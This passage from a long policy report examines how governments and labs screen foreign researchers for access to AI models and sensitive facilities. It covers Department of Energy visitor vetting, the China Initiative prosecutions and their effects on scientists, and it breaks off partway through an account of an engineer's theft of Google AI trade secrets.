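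UK AISI had been a close partner of Anthropic until then. Anthropic had earlier described daily contact with its British and American government testers during critical phases of their work. In April the institute tested an earlier model, Mythos Preview, which was the first to complete the institute's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

Anthropic gave no public explanation at the time. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says the company had not responded by publication. A Cabinet Office spokesperson avoided criticising Anthropic and said the institute still worked closely with it. According to the Financial Times, British officials privately feared that American companies were becoming more protectionist.

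Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expected more cases like this. He argued that the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that a network of foreign institutes with early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

American organisations reportedly got the model when UK AISI didn't, and neither article mentions a concern about anyone who works at the institute. The institution's country may therefore have counted for more than any tester's citizenship or record. But a tight schedule or a disagreement over terms could also explain the difference, and one case doesn't show a policy. OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra only a week earlier. ENISA received the older Mythos 5 that month, so Anthropic wasn't refusing all European bodies.

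Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said that UK AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. If he is right, the American testers can't easily do the work that the British institute would have done. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and copyright, said that an institute that relies on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth", and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. A British law might not be enough on its own, though, if the US government restricted the export of a model that the law required a company to hand over.

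Anthropic opened Mythos 5.1 to a wider group about five weeks after its release by expanding the Cyber Verification Program. An individual bug hunter in Manchester, for example, could then apply for access with a passport and a paid plan. If approved, she would have faced fewer cybersecurity blocks, but her findings would have come too late to affect the release.

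## How US national laboratories vet foreign visitors

Foreign researchers may also need access to government computers and experts, which is subject to different rules. The US Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories run some of the world's largest supercomputers, and their weapons scientists can tell whether a model's answer about a bomb is right. Three of them, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, work mainly for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the department's nuclear weapons agency. CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has its own rules for visiting researchers.

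### Who counts as foreign

The U.S. Department of Energy's Order 142.3C, *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026), sets the rules for foreign nationals' access to unclassified work. It replaced a 2021 version on 31 March. Classified work requires a Q or L clearance. Contractors run most of the laboratories, so the department writes the order into their contracts.

The order covers everyone who isn't a US citizen or national, including permanent residents. When Lin Yue, the hypothetical researcher, had a green card, an AI company could have shown her export-controlled source code without a licence, but a national laboratory would still have had to vet her.

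The Energy Department defines a visitor's nationality more broadly than the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does. A visitor falls into a country's category if she was born there, is a citizen, works for an employer based there or represents an organisation there. If she has ties to several countries, the laboratory follows the strictest of their rules. BIS treats a Chinese-born Canadian as Canadian, but an Energy Department laboratory would put her in the Chinese category, along with a British academic employed by a Chinese university.

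The department keeps a list of sensitive countries, whose nationals need extra review. The list includes friendly countries as well as hostile ones. Published versions have named India, Israel and Taiwan, and the department added South Korea in 2025. Stricter rules apply to "countries of risk" such as China, which the department selects partly from intelligence assessments, and to state sponsors of terrorism, which the State Department designates.

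### From the host's request to a decision

Suppose Arjun, the invented Indian engineer, wants to spend six months at Argonne, a laboratory near Chicago, studying how well AI models find software flaws.

Arjun can't apply on his own. He needs a host, a staff member who understands the work and takes responsibility for his conduct at the laboratory. In the request, the host states what information and technology Arjun will use, which areas he will enter, why he needs access and which of the department's programmes his visit would advance. Some employees can't host him. A Chinese citizen on the staff can't host anyone from a sensitive country, and a citizen of a state sponsor of terrorism can't host any foreign national.

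Arjun gives his contact details, passport number and citizenships, past and present. As a researcher, he also submits a CV that covers every job since he was 18 and leaves no gaps in the past ten years. He signs a statement that the CV is complete, and he could face criminal penalties if it isn't.

A colleague from a country of risk has to fill in a much longer questionnaire. It asks for:

- all her published papers and co-authors, her patents, and the journals she has reviewed for in the past ten years;
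- contact details for her PhD supervisor, if she finished within the past ten years;
- any money from a country-of-risk government in the past seven years, including from schemes that recruit scientists;
- any service in such a country's military, intelligence or security agencies;
- any close relatives who work for such a government.

Lin's former supervisor, who has military funding, could appear on this form as both her adviser and a co-author, whereas an export-law check would have missed him.

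The laboratory also has to decide whether the work involves a "sensitive subject". Sensitive subjects include export-controlled technology, information about weaknesses in computer systems, and fields that the department restricts in its Science and Technology Risk Matrix, a list of emerging research that other controls don't cover. Arjun's study of software flaws might well count as one.

Counterintelligence staff then run an "indices check", which means asking other agencies, including the FBI, whether they already have information about the visitor. This check is much shallower than a clearance investigation, and a spy who had never attracted attention could pass it.

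Only US citizens can approve a foreign visitor's access. The local Energy Department office usually has this power and can delegate it to the laboratory's director, but officials in Washington decide some cases.

| Visitor | Record check before access | Final decision | Longest single approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a country not on the list, for non-sensitive work in a low-security area | Not required | Local office or laboratory | Four years |
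| From another sensitive country, such as India | Yes, except for research at some shared facilities | Local office or laboratory | Two years |
| From a country of risk, in an unrestricted field | Yes | Local office or laboratory | Two years |
| From a country of risk, in a restricted field | Yes, with enhanced vetting | An under secretary | Two years |
| From a state sponsor of terrorism, without a green card | Yes | The energy secretary or a senior deputy | Two years |

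If a request involves a restricted field, the local office must first agree to pursue it, and someone must explain in writing how it would benefit the United States. If local officials and counterintelligence officers disagree about the risk, the dispute can go up to an under secretary. The order sets out no appeal for visitors the department rejects.

Each laboratory's security plan sets out when visitors need an escort and how many visitors one host can reasonably look after. If officials learn something new about a visitor, they have 30 days to decide whether to suspend, end or continue the visitor's access. Even after approval, Arjun couldn't directly supervise a contractor's employee who had a clearance unless a senior official granted a waiver. This restriction could limit a foreign scientist's career at a laboratory where many staff are cleared.

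### How long it takes

The Department of Energy recommends entering a request at least 45 days before the visit if the record check must be finished first. Young's *Updated DOE Requirements for Jefferson Lab Access by Certain Foreign National* told staff at the Virginia laboratory in December 2025 to allow that long for the affected groups. Visitors from other countries still needed only seven days' notice unless their work was sensitive.

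Congress has said, in a nonbinding statement, that these checks should take no more than 15 days. In urgent cases, officials can ask for a counterintelligence consultation instead of waiting for the check, unless the laboratory wants to employ the person. They must wait 60 days before asking for a consultation on people from state sponsors of terrorism, or on people from countries of risk in restricted fields.

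These delays may not matter much for a two-year fellowship, but they are too long for pre-deployment testing that lasts about a week. A laboratory that wanted help from a Chinese expert would need to start her paperwork more than a month before the model arrived.

### Logging in from elsewhere

Order 142.3C also applies to researchers who never visit, because it defines access to include remote use of the department's information or technology. A researcher in Toronto, for example, needs approval to run an experiment on a supercomputer in Illinois, but not to read non-sensitive results that are already public.

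The rules are looser at user facilities, such as the large computing centres at Oak Ridge, Argonne and Berkeley, where outside scientists apply for time on expensive equipment. A Chinese citizen doing research there under a user agreement avoids the extra review for restricted fields, but she must still complete the questionnaire and pass the record check before she can log in. An Indian citizen may be able to start while the check is still running.

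A safety researcher could therefore find it easier to get time on a supercomputer than a job with the team that runs it. The exception makes sense if the experiment reveals little about the laboratory's own work and the facility can see what remote users are doing. In a June 2026 letter published in EIN Presswire's *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs*, the Republican senators Mike Lee and Tom Cotton said that the department had found thousands of remote users working with limited oversight. They also cited its figure of more than 5,000 uses of these facilities by Chinese nationals in fiscal year 2025, which doesn't separate remote use from use in person.

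### The four-country bar

The nuclear weapons laboratories exclude some people regardless of how well they do in vetting. In December 2024 Congress barred citizens and "agents" of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea through the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. The bar applied from 15 April 2025 to the non-public areas of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia (Ambrose, 2024). It also covers nuclear weapons factories and sites that support the Navy's nuclear propulsion.

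The current text of the prohibition, in the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on access to national security laboratories by foreign visitors*, lets the department admit permanent residents, international nuclear inspectors and people taking part in certain treaty-based exchanges on weapons proliferation. The prohibition also doesn't cover buildings with no direct connection to NNSA's work. Order 142.3C describes the prohibition as absolute and doesn't repeat the exemption for permanent residents. A Los Alamos job notice on Monster does repeat it, and says the prohibition applies to citizens of Hong Kong and Macau.

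The ban depends on citizenship, not birthplace. A Chinese-born Canadian who no longer has Chinese citizenship can apply to visit Livermore unless she is an agent of one of the four countries. She would, however, face the stricter review for countries of risk. Lin couldn't have visited on her old work visa, but she could have applied as soon as she got her green card.

The energy secretary can waive the bar for an individual, but must certify to Congress at least 30 days before the visit that:

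- admitting the person is in the interests of national security;
- she won't see classified information or nuclear secrets;
- the department has consulted other agencies about reducing the risks;
- her record check didn't reveal any previously unreported link with the military or intelligence services of one of the four countries.

Because the record check has to come first, a waiver could easily take two and a half months. The department doesn't appear to have published how many waivers it has granted, so outsiders can't tell whether it's possible to get one in practice.

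In AI safety, the ban is most relevant to tests of what models know about nuclear weapons, but citizens of the four countries could rarely have joined the classified part of this work even without the ban. Its main effect is on unclassified research at the same sites, such as work on how models reason or how to make them more reliable.

### The 1999 precedent

Congress had restricted visits to these laboratories a quarter century earlier. In May 1999, a House committee led by Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American nuclear warheads. By then, suspicion had fallen on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American citizen who worked on weapons software at Los Alamos. The laboratory had dismissed him in March.

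In December 1999 prosecutors charged Lee with 59 counts of mishandling nuclear information, mainly for copying weapons files to unsecured computers and portable tapes. They never charged him with spying for China. He spent about nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count, prosecutors dropped the other 58, and the judge apologised to him for the way the government had detained him.

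While the case was under way, Congress suspended visits by citizens of sensitive countries to the non-public parts of the three weapons laboratories until officials could certify that the laboratories had adequate safeguards. The energy secretary could grant waivers in the meantime. The same law required a record check for later visitors from these countries. An early codified version, in the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on access to national laboratories by foreign visitors from sensitive countries*, used the department's list of sensitive countries as of 1 January 1999.

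The moratorium wouldn't have stopped Lee, who was a citizen with a clearance. But lawmakers had other reasons to worry about visitors. In 1997 GAO had found that two of the three laboratories ran background checks on only about 5 per cent of visitors from sensitive countries. In June 1999 a presidential advisory panel led by former senator Warren Rudman also concluded that the department had neglected security for years, but it thought some people had exaggerated the damage from Chinese espionage.

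The reaction also harmed the laboratories. In 2000 the energy secretary asked two former members of Congress, Howard Baker and Lee Hamilton, to investigate the disappearance of two classified hard drives at Los Alamos. They found that morale and productivity had suffered badly, and warned that perfect security would be worthless at a laboratory that could no longer do good science. They blamed the Lee case, the hard-drive investigation and the new security rules together, so it is unclear from their review how much of the damage the visitor moratorium caused. Some Asian American academics also called on scientists not to apply for jobs at the laboratories.

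### Looser rules, then tighter ones

In a March 2010 memo, then deputy energy secretary Poneman announced changes to the department's checks to remove "unnecessary administrative burdens" (Poneman, 2010). Visitors from sensitive countries could now enter ordinary work areas before their record checks were complete if they wouldn't see sensitive information. At the weapons laboratories, the checks still had to be complete before these visitors could enter such areas.

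The department's inspector general at the time, Gregory Friedman, was more worried about gaps. Lobsenz reports that Friedman's reviews found improvements but also significant lapses in the procedures for foreign visitors and for staff who no longer needed access to sensitive data. One of NNSA's laboratories let researchers from non-sensitive countries bring in their own laptops. The laboratory was relying on the country list for protection, but an infected laptop can be dangerous whatever its owner's nationality.

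From late 2017, according to Berkeley Lab, the Department of Energy exempted universities doing fundamental research from its vetting rules if their foreign researchers didn't enter its sites. It withdrew the exemption in December 2019. The current order exempts non-sensitive information that researchers plan to publish and share widely, which may cover some of the same work.

In late 2025 the department reversed much of what remained of the 2010 approach. Berkeley Lab told its staff that visitors from sensitive countries would need approval before coming on site, and new employees from these countries would need it before their start date.

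The auditors and the scientists may both be right, because they looked at different things. Auditors checked whether laboratories followed the procedures and found that they often didn't. Baker and Hamilton looked at how the procedures affected staff. Neither kind of review measured how many thefts stricter checks would have prevented or how much research they would have hindered.

### Proposals for a wider ban

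Some members of Congress want to extend the bar to all 17 laboratories. Lee and Cotton introduced the Guarding American Technology from Exploitation (GATE) Act in March 2025, and said in June 2026 that Democrats on the Senate energy committee were blocking it. *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (Kredo, 2026) describes a House version from August 2026, which would add Cuba to the four countries. Each waiver would need clearance from both the Energy Department and the FBI, and officials would have to tell Congress about it within 30 days.

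The proposed ban would affect far more people at the civilian laboratories than the current ban does at the weapons sites. According to the June letter, Chinese nationals made about 1,900 short visits in fiscal year 2025 and held about 1,300 long research assignments and about 2,100 jobs. These categories may overlap, so adding them could count some people more than once. The senators call the figures proof of "systemic exposure". The figures show that many Chinese scientists have access, but not how many took anything they shouldn't have.

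Supporters of a ban argue that vetting can't work well enough. In January 2026, eleven senators asked the energy secretary to bar Chinese citizens from working at the laboratories, according to The Tribune's *US senators urge ban on Chinese citizens at national labs*. They said that Chinese law obliges citizens to help the intelligence services and that Beijing intimidates people abroad. On this view, an honest scientist with a clean record could still become a risk after passing the check. The senators also doubted that the department could properly vet so many people, especially when China conceals their links to the Communist Party.

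The first part of this argument has some force, because a record check covers the past and can't predict a threat against someone's parents. But the GATE Act would bar people by current nationality, so it would not cover a naturalised American with parents in Chengdu, who could face the same pressure. The second part could equally support hiring more counterintelligence staff or concentrating on the most sensitive projects, which the department already tries to do with its risk matrix.

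The senators linked their request to the Genesis Mission, a national AI programme that President Trump launched in November 2025. It is meant to put the department's supercomputers, scientific data and AI models on one platform. Trump's executive order told the department to create procedures that ensure the highest standards of vetting for users and collaborators, and to make sure that partners outside government follow the rules on classification, privacy and export control.

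The executive order doesn't exclude any nationality, and the department doesn't appear to have published a separate citizenship rule for the platform. Order 142.3C presumably applies to foreign users of the platform's unclassified parts, since it covers remote access. The GATE Act could change this if Congress extended its restrictions on entering the laboratories to cover the use of their computers.

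### NIST's guest researchers

Order 142.3C doesn't apply at NIST. Many scientists there are guests from universities and other institutions. In Boulder Reporting Lab's *At Boulder's NIST, three-year cap on international researchers sparks fears* (2026), an anonymous official estimated that about 500 of NIST's nearly 6,000 scientists, staff and research associates were international guest researchers. At least half of the 500 were probably graduate students or recent PhDs.

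In early February 2026, staff learned that NIST planned to limit foreign researchers' stays to three years. The head of one of its laboratories confirmed the policy at a staff meeting on 4 February, but NIST hadn't published it. Physics Today's *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens* points out that a PhD often takes five years or more, so the limit would affect students most. In its first public statement, NIST said the policy was meant to protect American science. Boulder Reporting Lab noted that the statement didn't address scientists' concerns about the policy's effects.

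In a letter dated 19 February, House Science Committee Democrats (2026) objected to the secrecy as well as the limit. They told NIST to stop until Congress had considered whether the changes were necessary, and said the rollout had left NIST's scientists and visiting researchers "in the dark". NIST's acting director, Craig Burkhardt, didn't reply by their deadline of 25 February.

On 6 March Burkhardt sent researchers their first written message about the policy. He told them there was "no explicit ban" on associates from any country and no mandatory limit on how long they could stay, according to Boulder Reporting Lab. Managers could presumably still refuse to renew a particular researcher's agreement, although the message looked like a retreat. An unwritten policy is also harder to plan around than a strict published one, because a student can't tell whether she will be able to finish her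 thesis.

It is unclear from these accounts whether the policy affected anyone at CAISI. Foreign researchers can rarely take ordinary jobs there, so a guest agreement may be one of their few ways to work with its staff. If NIST imposed a three-year limit, a visiting expert could still help with many rounds of model testing, but a doctoral student whose thesis relied on CAISI's work might have to leave before finishing.

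## The China Initiative and its effects on researchers

The US Justice Department ran its China Initiative, a programme of criminal investigation and prosecution, from November 2018 to February 2022. The programme didn't decide who could enter a laboratory or use a computer, but it affected many of the same people as nationality screens do. Researchers have studied its effects on scientists much more closely than the effects of any rule on access to AI models.

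### From espionage to undisclosed ties

Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the China Initiative by declaring that Chinese economic espionage was increasing rapidly and that "enough is enough", according to Lewis's *Criminalizing China*. AAJA Voices' *It won't take long until it's my turn* reports that he wanted prosecutors to pursue theft in "research labs and universities" as well as in companies.

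Officials were especially worried about talent programmes, through which China pays scientists abroad to bring their work to China. ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025) describes economic espionage as a significant part of the Thousand Talents Program, the best known of these, which began in 2008. But the Trump administration acknowledged in a November 2020 report, cited in ASBMB's *Two years of the DOJ's China Initiative*, that joining a talent programme wasn't necessarily illegal.

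To convict someone of economic espionage, prosecutors must prove that she stole a trade secret, intending or knowing that the theft would benefit a foreign government. This is hard to prove against a university scientist who plans to publish her results anyway. Prosecutors can much more easily show that she left a Chinese job or grant off a federal form. They increasingly charged academics with fraud or false statements for such omissions, and these became known as research integrity cases.

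Prosecutors also charged several visiting researchers with hiding links to the Chinese military when they applied for visas. They dropped five of these cases in 2021. The Los Angeles Times article *Why Trump's anti-spy 'China Initiative' is unraveling* (2021) reports that FBI analysts had by then written that affiliation with the army's civilian service was an "unreliable indicator" that someone was concealing military ties, and an even weaker sign of technology transfer.

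### Two ways of counting the cases

The Justice Department never published a definition of a China Initiative case. In 2021, reporters at MIT Technology Review built their own database of 77 cases and about 150 defendants. Only about a quarter of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. Nearly 90 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. By then, about a quarter of the defendants had pleaded guilty or been convicted at trial. Many of the others were awaiting trial or living in China, out of reach of American courts.

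MIT Technology Review's reporters started by comparing the Justice Department's press releases with court documents, as they explain in The China Project's *Inside the DOJ's China Initiative with the MIT Technology Review*. They then added cases that officials had acknowledged as part of the initiative but that weren't on its web page, such as the one against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT.

The department's list contained selected examples, 39 in March 2020 according to Lewis. Officials removed dozens of defendants from the page after the magazine sent them questions. The database is therefore the better guide to how cases ended, although the reporters had to judge which cases to include.

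Academics were a minority of the defendants. By November 2020 the Justice Department had won convictions in only three cases involving academics, according to ASBMB. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) puts the number of academics prosecuted at about two dozen. Rowe's law review study of prosecutions of professors found that almost all of the professors had been convicted of some crime but none had been charged with economic espionage. At least one of the convictions has since been overturned on appeal.

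### Four professors

Anming Hu, a Chinese-born Canadian citizen, studied nanotechnology at the University of Tennessee. In 2020 prosecutors accused him of hiding a second post at a Beijing university while he worked on NASA grants, which by law can't fund collaboration with China. At his trial, an FBI agent admitted giving the university false information that linked Hu to the Chinese military. The jury couldn't agree on a verdict, and in September 2021 the judge acquitted him of every charge. The university, which had fired him, later reinstated him.

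FBI agents arrested Chen in January 2021 for allegedly failing to disclose ties to China. Many of his colleagues were outraged, according to The Wire China, and MIT paid for his defence. Prosecutors dropped the case a year later, after Energy Department officials reportedly told them that its grant form hadn't required the disclosures. "For 371 days, my family and I went through a living hell," Chen said, according to Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* (2022). His laboratory had closed and his research group had dispersed.

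Franklin Tao, a chemical engineer at the University of Kansas, came to the FBI's attention through a visiting scholar who was angry with him over credit for a paper. Prosecutors said he had concealed a post at Fuzhou University. A jury convicted him of wire fraud and making a false statement in April 2022. The judge threw out the fraud convictions, and in July 2024 an appeals court reversed the false statement conviction because the statement couldn't have affected any funding decision. By then the case had lasted almost five years, and Tao had lost his job.

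Charles Lieber, the head of Harvard's chemistry department, had a Thousand Talents contract worth up to $50,000 a month. He lied about it to federal investigators and didn't report the income on his tax returns. A jury convicted him on six counts in December 2021. The China Project's *TikTok is the focus of U.S. lawmakers* reports that he was sentenced on 26 April 2023 to the two days he had already spent in jail, six months of home confinement and a fine. He moved to a university post in Shenzhen in 2025.

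Lieber is the only one of the four whose convictions still stand, and the only one who isn't of Chinese descent. His case supports the government's argument that some scientists lied about large payments. Hu's and Tao's cases suggest that investigators sometimes began with weak evidence and kept going. Critics compared these cases with the prosecution of Wen Ho Lee two decades earlier.

### The NIH inquiries

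The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most federal medical research, ran a separate campaign. In August 2018 its director wrote to American universities about undisclosed foreign funding, and the agency began asking them about individual scientists. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) reports that by July 2021 the known inquiries covered 214 scientists at 93 or more institutions, and that 90 per cent involved money or activities in China.

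Few of these scientists faced criminal charges. NIH gives its grants to the university, so it could pressure a scientist through her employer. The university investigated, knowing that its own funding might be at risk, and decided whether to keep her. The journal *Science* reported in 2023 that 103 of 246 scientists named in these inquiries had lost their jobs. One adviser told the *Los Angeles Times* that almost all of the ten or so targeted university researchers he had counselled had been fired or pressed to leave.

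Some of these scientists had probably broken the disclosure rules, and agencies need to know who else pays a scientist to spot conflicts of interest. But scientists who resigned under pressure had no trial at which to contest the evidence. *Pandora's Box* reports that in 2024 Monica Bertagnolli, then the NIH's director, acknowledged that the government's actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian American and Asian researchers.

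### Fear and departures

Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent at US universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72 per cent didn't feel safe as academic researchers, 42 per cent were afraid to conduct research, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had received federal grants, 45 per cent wanted to avoid applying for more. The most common reason, given by 84 per cent of that group, was fear of legal liability for mistakes on forms.

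The survey didn't use a random sample. The Asian American Scholar Forum, which academics had founded in response to Chen's arrest, distributed it through its members and professional associations. Xie and colleagues warn that frightened people may have been more likely to answer, and that respondents knew what the survey was for. Both biases would exaggerate the harm. The survey also had no comparison group and no data on how people felt before 2018. Anti-Asian violence worried respondents almost as much as government investigations did (65 and 67 per cent), so not all of the fear came from the initiative.

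The study also used the addresses on scientific papers to track departures, counting people with Chinese surnames who had first published at an American institution and later published only from abroad. The final version, published in 2023, counted 19,955 departures between 2010 and 2021, with the annual number rising from 900 to 2,621, according to Stanford SCCEI's *Reverse Brain Drain?*. The share going to mainland China and Hong Kong rose from 48 to 67 per cent. The study estimated that the departure rate was 75 per cent higher in the last three years and linked the increase to the launch of the initiative, according to Chemistry World.

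That estimate doesn't show that the initiative caused the increase, because departures were already rising quickly. The 2022 preprint's yearly figures for moves to China alone add up to 715 in 2015, 1,062 in 2018 and 1,490 in 2021, a rise of 49 per cent in the three years before the launch and 40 per cent in the three years after it. Nearly two-thirds of the later rise came in 2021, during the pandemic. But the preprint dates each move by the person's first paper from a new address, so some people who left because of the initiative wouldn't appear until years later, or at all.

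The departures are good evidence that the United States was losing more scientists, but China was also spending heavily on science and offering returning researchers money and prestige, which makes it harder to tell why the scientists left.

### Did their research suffer?

Jia and colleagues compared two groups of American life scientists: 35,140 senior researchers who had published with someone at a Chinese institution between 2010 and 2014, and 78,086 who had worked with colleagues in other foreign countries but not China. They then measured how the gap between the groups changed after 2018. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally.

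The scientists with Chinese collaborators published about 2 per cent fewer biomedical papers than expected, and their papers in that field received about 10 per cent fewer citations. The data don't show whether the work got worse or other scientists became less willing to cite it. The study found no sign that the groups were already diverging before the investigations.

The pandemic is the most obvious rival explanation, since China closed its borders for almost three years, which could have harmed researchers with Chinese collaborators more than those with French ones. Jia and colleagues reply that the decline began in 2019 and was larger in fields that relied more on NIH money. But papers from 2019 collected most of their citations later, so the timing doesn't completely rule out the pandemic. Visa policy is another possible explanation. The US government shortened some Chinese students'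 visas in 2018 and barred others with military links in 2020, and several of the 12 scientists Jia and colleagues interviewed had used their Chinese collaborations to recruit students.

The interviews make it more plausible that the inquiries caused some of the damage. Two of the scientists had lost NIH funding for several years, and one of them had nearly closed their laboratory. Others had never been investigated but no longer started projects with Chinese colleagues, because any reporting mistake might attract scrutiny.

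*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares two matched groups of US-based researchers in science and engineering. The first group was 6,926 scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese co-authors. The second was 13,685 similar scientists who had collaborated only with other countries. After 2018, the first group received 17.5 per cent less federal funding a year than the second. By the end of 2021, 92 per cent of the first group were still publishing, compared with 95 per cent of the second.

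Many of these scientists changed topics. Chen moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics. Li and colleagues found that people who changed topics lost less funding on average, but that changing topics didn't help scientists of Asian descent, those early in their careers, or those in the most sensitive fields. Papers on a new subject also tended to get fewer citations.

The funding figures don't show whether agencies rejected these scientists more often or the scientists applied less. The study also counted anyone who published nothing for three years as having left research. That would include a computer scientist who took a job at a company that keeps its work secret, so the departure figures may overstate the loss in AI.

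Researchers in China were affected too. *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese researchers who had worked closely with American co-authors to those who had worked closely with Europeans. After 2018, the first group's citations fell by 6 per cent relative to the second group's, and the number of papers they published in top journals fell by about 9 per cent. This comparison accounts for the pandemic somewhat better because both groups lived in China, although the pandemic may have disrupted travel between China and the United States more than travel to Europe.

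Aghion and colleagues use "China Initiative" as a label for all the restrictions on scientific collaboration that the Trump administration introduced in 2018, including the NIH inquiries, so they can't isolate the effect of the prosecutions. They mention a similar study by Li and Wang that found a considerably smaller effect. Aghion and colleagues estimate that the lost collaborations reduced China's total papers by only about 4 per cent, and its papers in top journals by up to 20 per cent, while its output kept growing. This limits the success that some supporters of the programme might claim for slowing Chinese research.

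The events of 2018 and after therefore probably made American scientists with Chinese colleagues less productive and more cautious. None of these studies separates the effects of the China Initiative from those of the NIH inquiries, visa rules and general hostility between the two governments. They also do not measure how much espionage the programme prevented, which one would need to know to judge whether it justified the harm to research.

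### The defence, and the decision to end it

The Department of Justice argued that its focus on China reflected the pattern of crime. According to its web page, reproduced in the USC US-China Institute's *Information About the Department of Justice's China Initiative* (2021), about 80 per cent of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and around 60 per cent of its trade secret cases had some link to China. In June 2020 the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, said that more than 2,000 active investigations led back to the Chinese government.

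These figures show that Chinese espionage was a serious concern, and the programme's critics mostly agreed. But the figures depend partly on where investigators looked, and an open investigation may end without charges. They cover companies and hackers as well as universities, so they provide little evidence of how common spying was among professors.

In *Economic Espionage and Trade Secret Theft Cases in the US*, Mulvenon rejects the charge of racial bias. He argues that earlier research claiming to find it had serious flaws, and that nationality explains the pattern of cases better than ethnicity. If he is right, this would rebut the claim that investigators targeted people for their ancestry, but innocent Chinese citizens could still have come under suspicion because of their nationality. His argument also doesn't explain why so many of the people who felt threatened were Americans.

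Andrew Lelling, the prosecutor whose office charged both Lieber and Chen, said in December 2021 that the initiative had drifted and lost some of its focus. By then the Justice Department was reviewing it. In February 2022 Matthew Olsen, the head of the department's National Security Division, announced the end of the initiative. He said he hadn't found that prosecutors acted out of bias. But he said that grouping cases by country had fed "a harmful perception that the department applies a lower standard" to people with ties to China, as Inkstick's *An Elegy for the Justice Department's China Initiative* reports.

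Olsen didn't think the threat had receded. He said China "stands apart" in its use of espionage and hacking, and he replaced the initiative with a broader strategy that also covered Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to The China Project's *DOJ scraps the China Initiative*. Ambrose (2022) reports in *Discarding 'China Initiative' Label, DOJ Pledges Prosecutorial Restraint on Research Security* that the main change for academics was a higher bar for criminal charges. Senior officials would supervise these cases more closely and consider civil or administrative penalties when there was no clear threat to national or economic security.

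### Attempts to bring it back

Some members of Congress thought the department had given in to political pressure. In September 2024 the House of Representatives voted 237 to 180 to create a similar programme called the CCP Initiative, after the Chinese Communist Party. The Senate didn't vote on the bill before that Congress ended. In 2025 House appropriators tried again through instructions attached to the department's budget. Asian American groups and many scientists objected that such a programme would revive the fear of 2018. Neither attempt appears to have produced a law requiring a new programme by late 2026.

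Congress has had more success in restricting access, for example with the four-country bar at the nuclear weapons laboratories, which it passed three months after the House vote. The Justice Department can still prosecute researchers without a special programme, because the fraud and false-statement laws it used against Hu and Tao remain in force.

Restrictions on foreign collaboration could affect research in some of the same ways the initiative did. Britta Glennon, who studies international science at the Wharton School, told R&D World that researchers who lose a collaborator become permanently less productive.

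### What carries over to AI safety

Being refused access to a model is much less serious than facing years in prison, as Hu and Chen did, because a safety researcher who fails a company's screen can usually keep her job and study an open-weight model instead. But a defendant can see the evidence against him and ask a judge to acquit him, while a researcher rejected by a company or national laboratory may never learn why. In that respect, the NIH inquiries are a closer comparison than the prosecutions, because institutions made private decisions about individuals under pressure from a government agency.

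The size of the effects is harder to generalise to AI safety research. Jia and colleagues studied life scientists, many of whom depend on NIH grants. AI safety researchers can also get money from companies and charities, and may not need a laboratory in China. A 17.5 per cent fall in federal funding therefore doesn't imply a similar fall in safety research. No comparable study appears to have measured how screening for access to frontier models affects potential applicants.

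Some evidence suggests that AI researchers respond to the same pressures. In the survey by Xie and colleagues, engineers and computer scientists were more likely than other respondents to consider avoiding federal grants, and fear of conducting research seemed to explain the difference. Xie and colleagues also mention Song-Chun Zhu, a leading computer vision researcher at UCLA who returned to China and became dean of Peking University's AI institute. An article popular on Chinese social media thanked Donald Trump for sending him back, but it doesn't establish why Zhu left.

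The harm spread well beyond the accused, which is the finding most relevant to screening. Jia and colleagues found that scientists at universities with publicly known investigations did no worse than those elsewhere. This could mean that fear spread across the whole profession, or that something other than the investigations, such as the pandemic, caused part of the decline. In interviews, people who had never received a letter described changing their plans, which supports the first explanation.

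A screen could deter people in a similar way, especially if it includes questions about their contacts, as the national laboratories' questionnaire for some foreign visitors does. Someone who fears being punished for a mistake on the form might not apply. Lin Yue, the invented researcher, might also stop writing papers with her old supervisor years before she needs access to a model. Records of refusals would not include either decision.

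## How well screening finds spies

The security case for screening depends on it keeping out people who would steal. Linwei Ding's theft from Google is the best-documented theft from an AI company, and he would have passed most of the checks described so far.

### The theft at Google

Ding, a Chinese citizen, moved to California in 2010, earned a master's degree and worked for two American chip companies. Google hired him as a software engineer in 2019. His job gave him access to confidential documents about the chips and software that Google uses to train large AI models.

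In May 2022 a Google engineer began copying the company's trade secrets. He pasted text and screenshots into the notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says that he had taken more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets by April 2023. Meanwhile, a Beijing start-up offered him a job as chief technology officer. He later founded his own company in China and told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

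Google missed most of this. According to The Wire China, Google's security staff noticed in early December 2023 that Ding had uploaded 66 files, and an investigator called him. Ding took the call in China, where he was raising money, while an intern in California swiped Ding's badge so that he would seem to be at work. Ding denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files, and the investigator closed the case.

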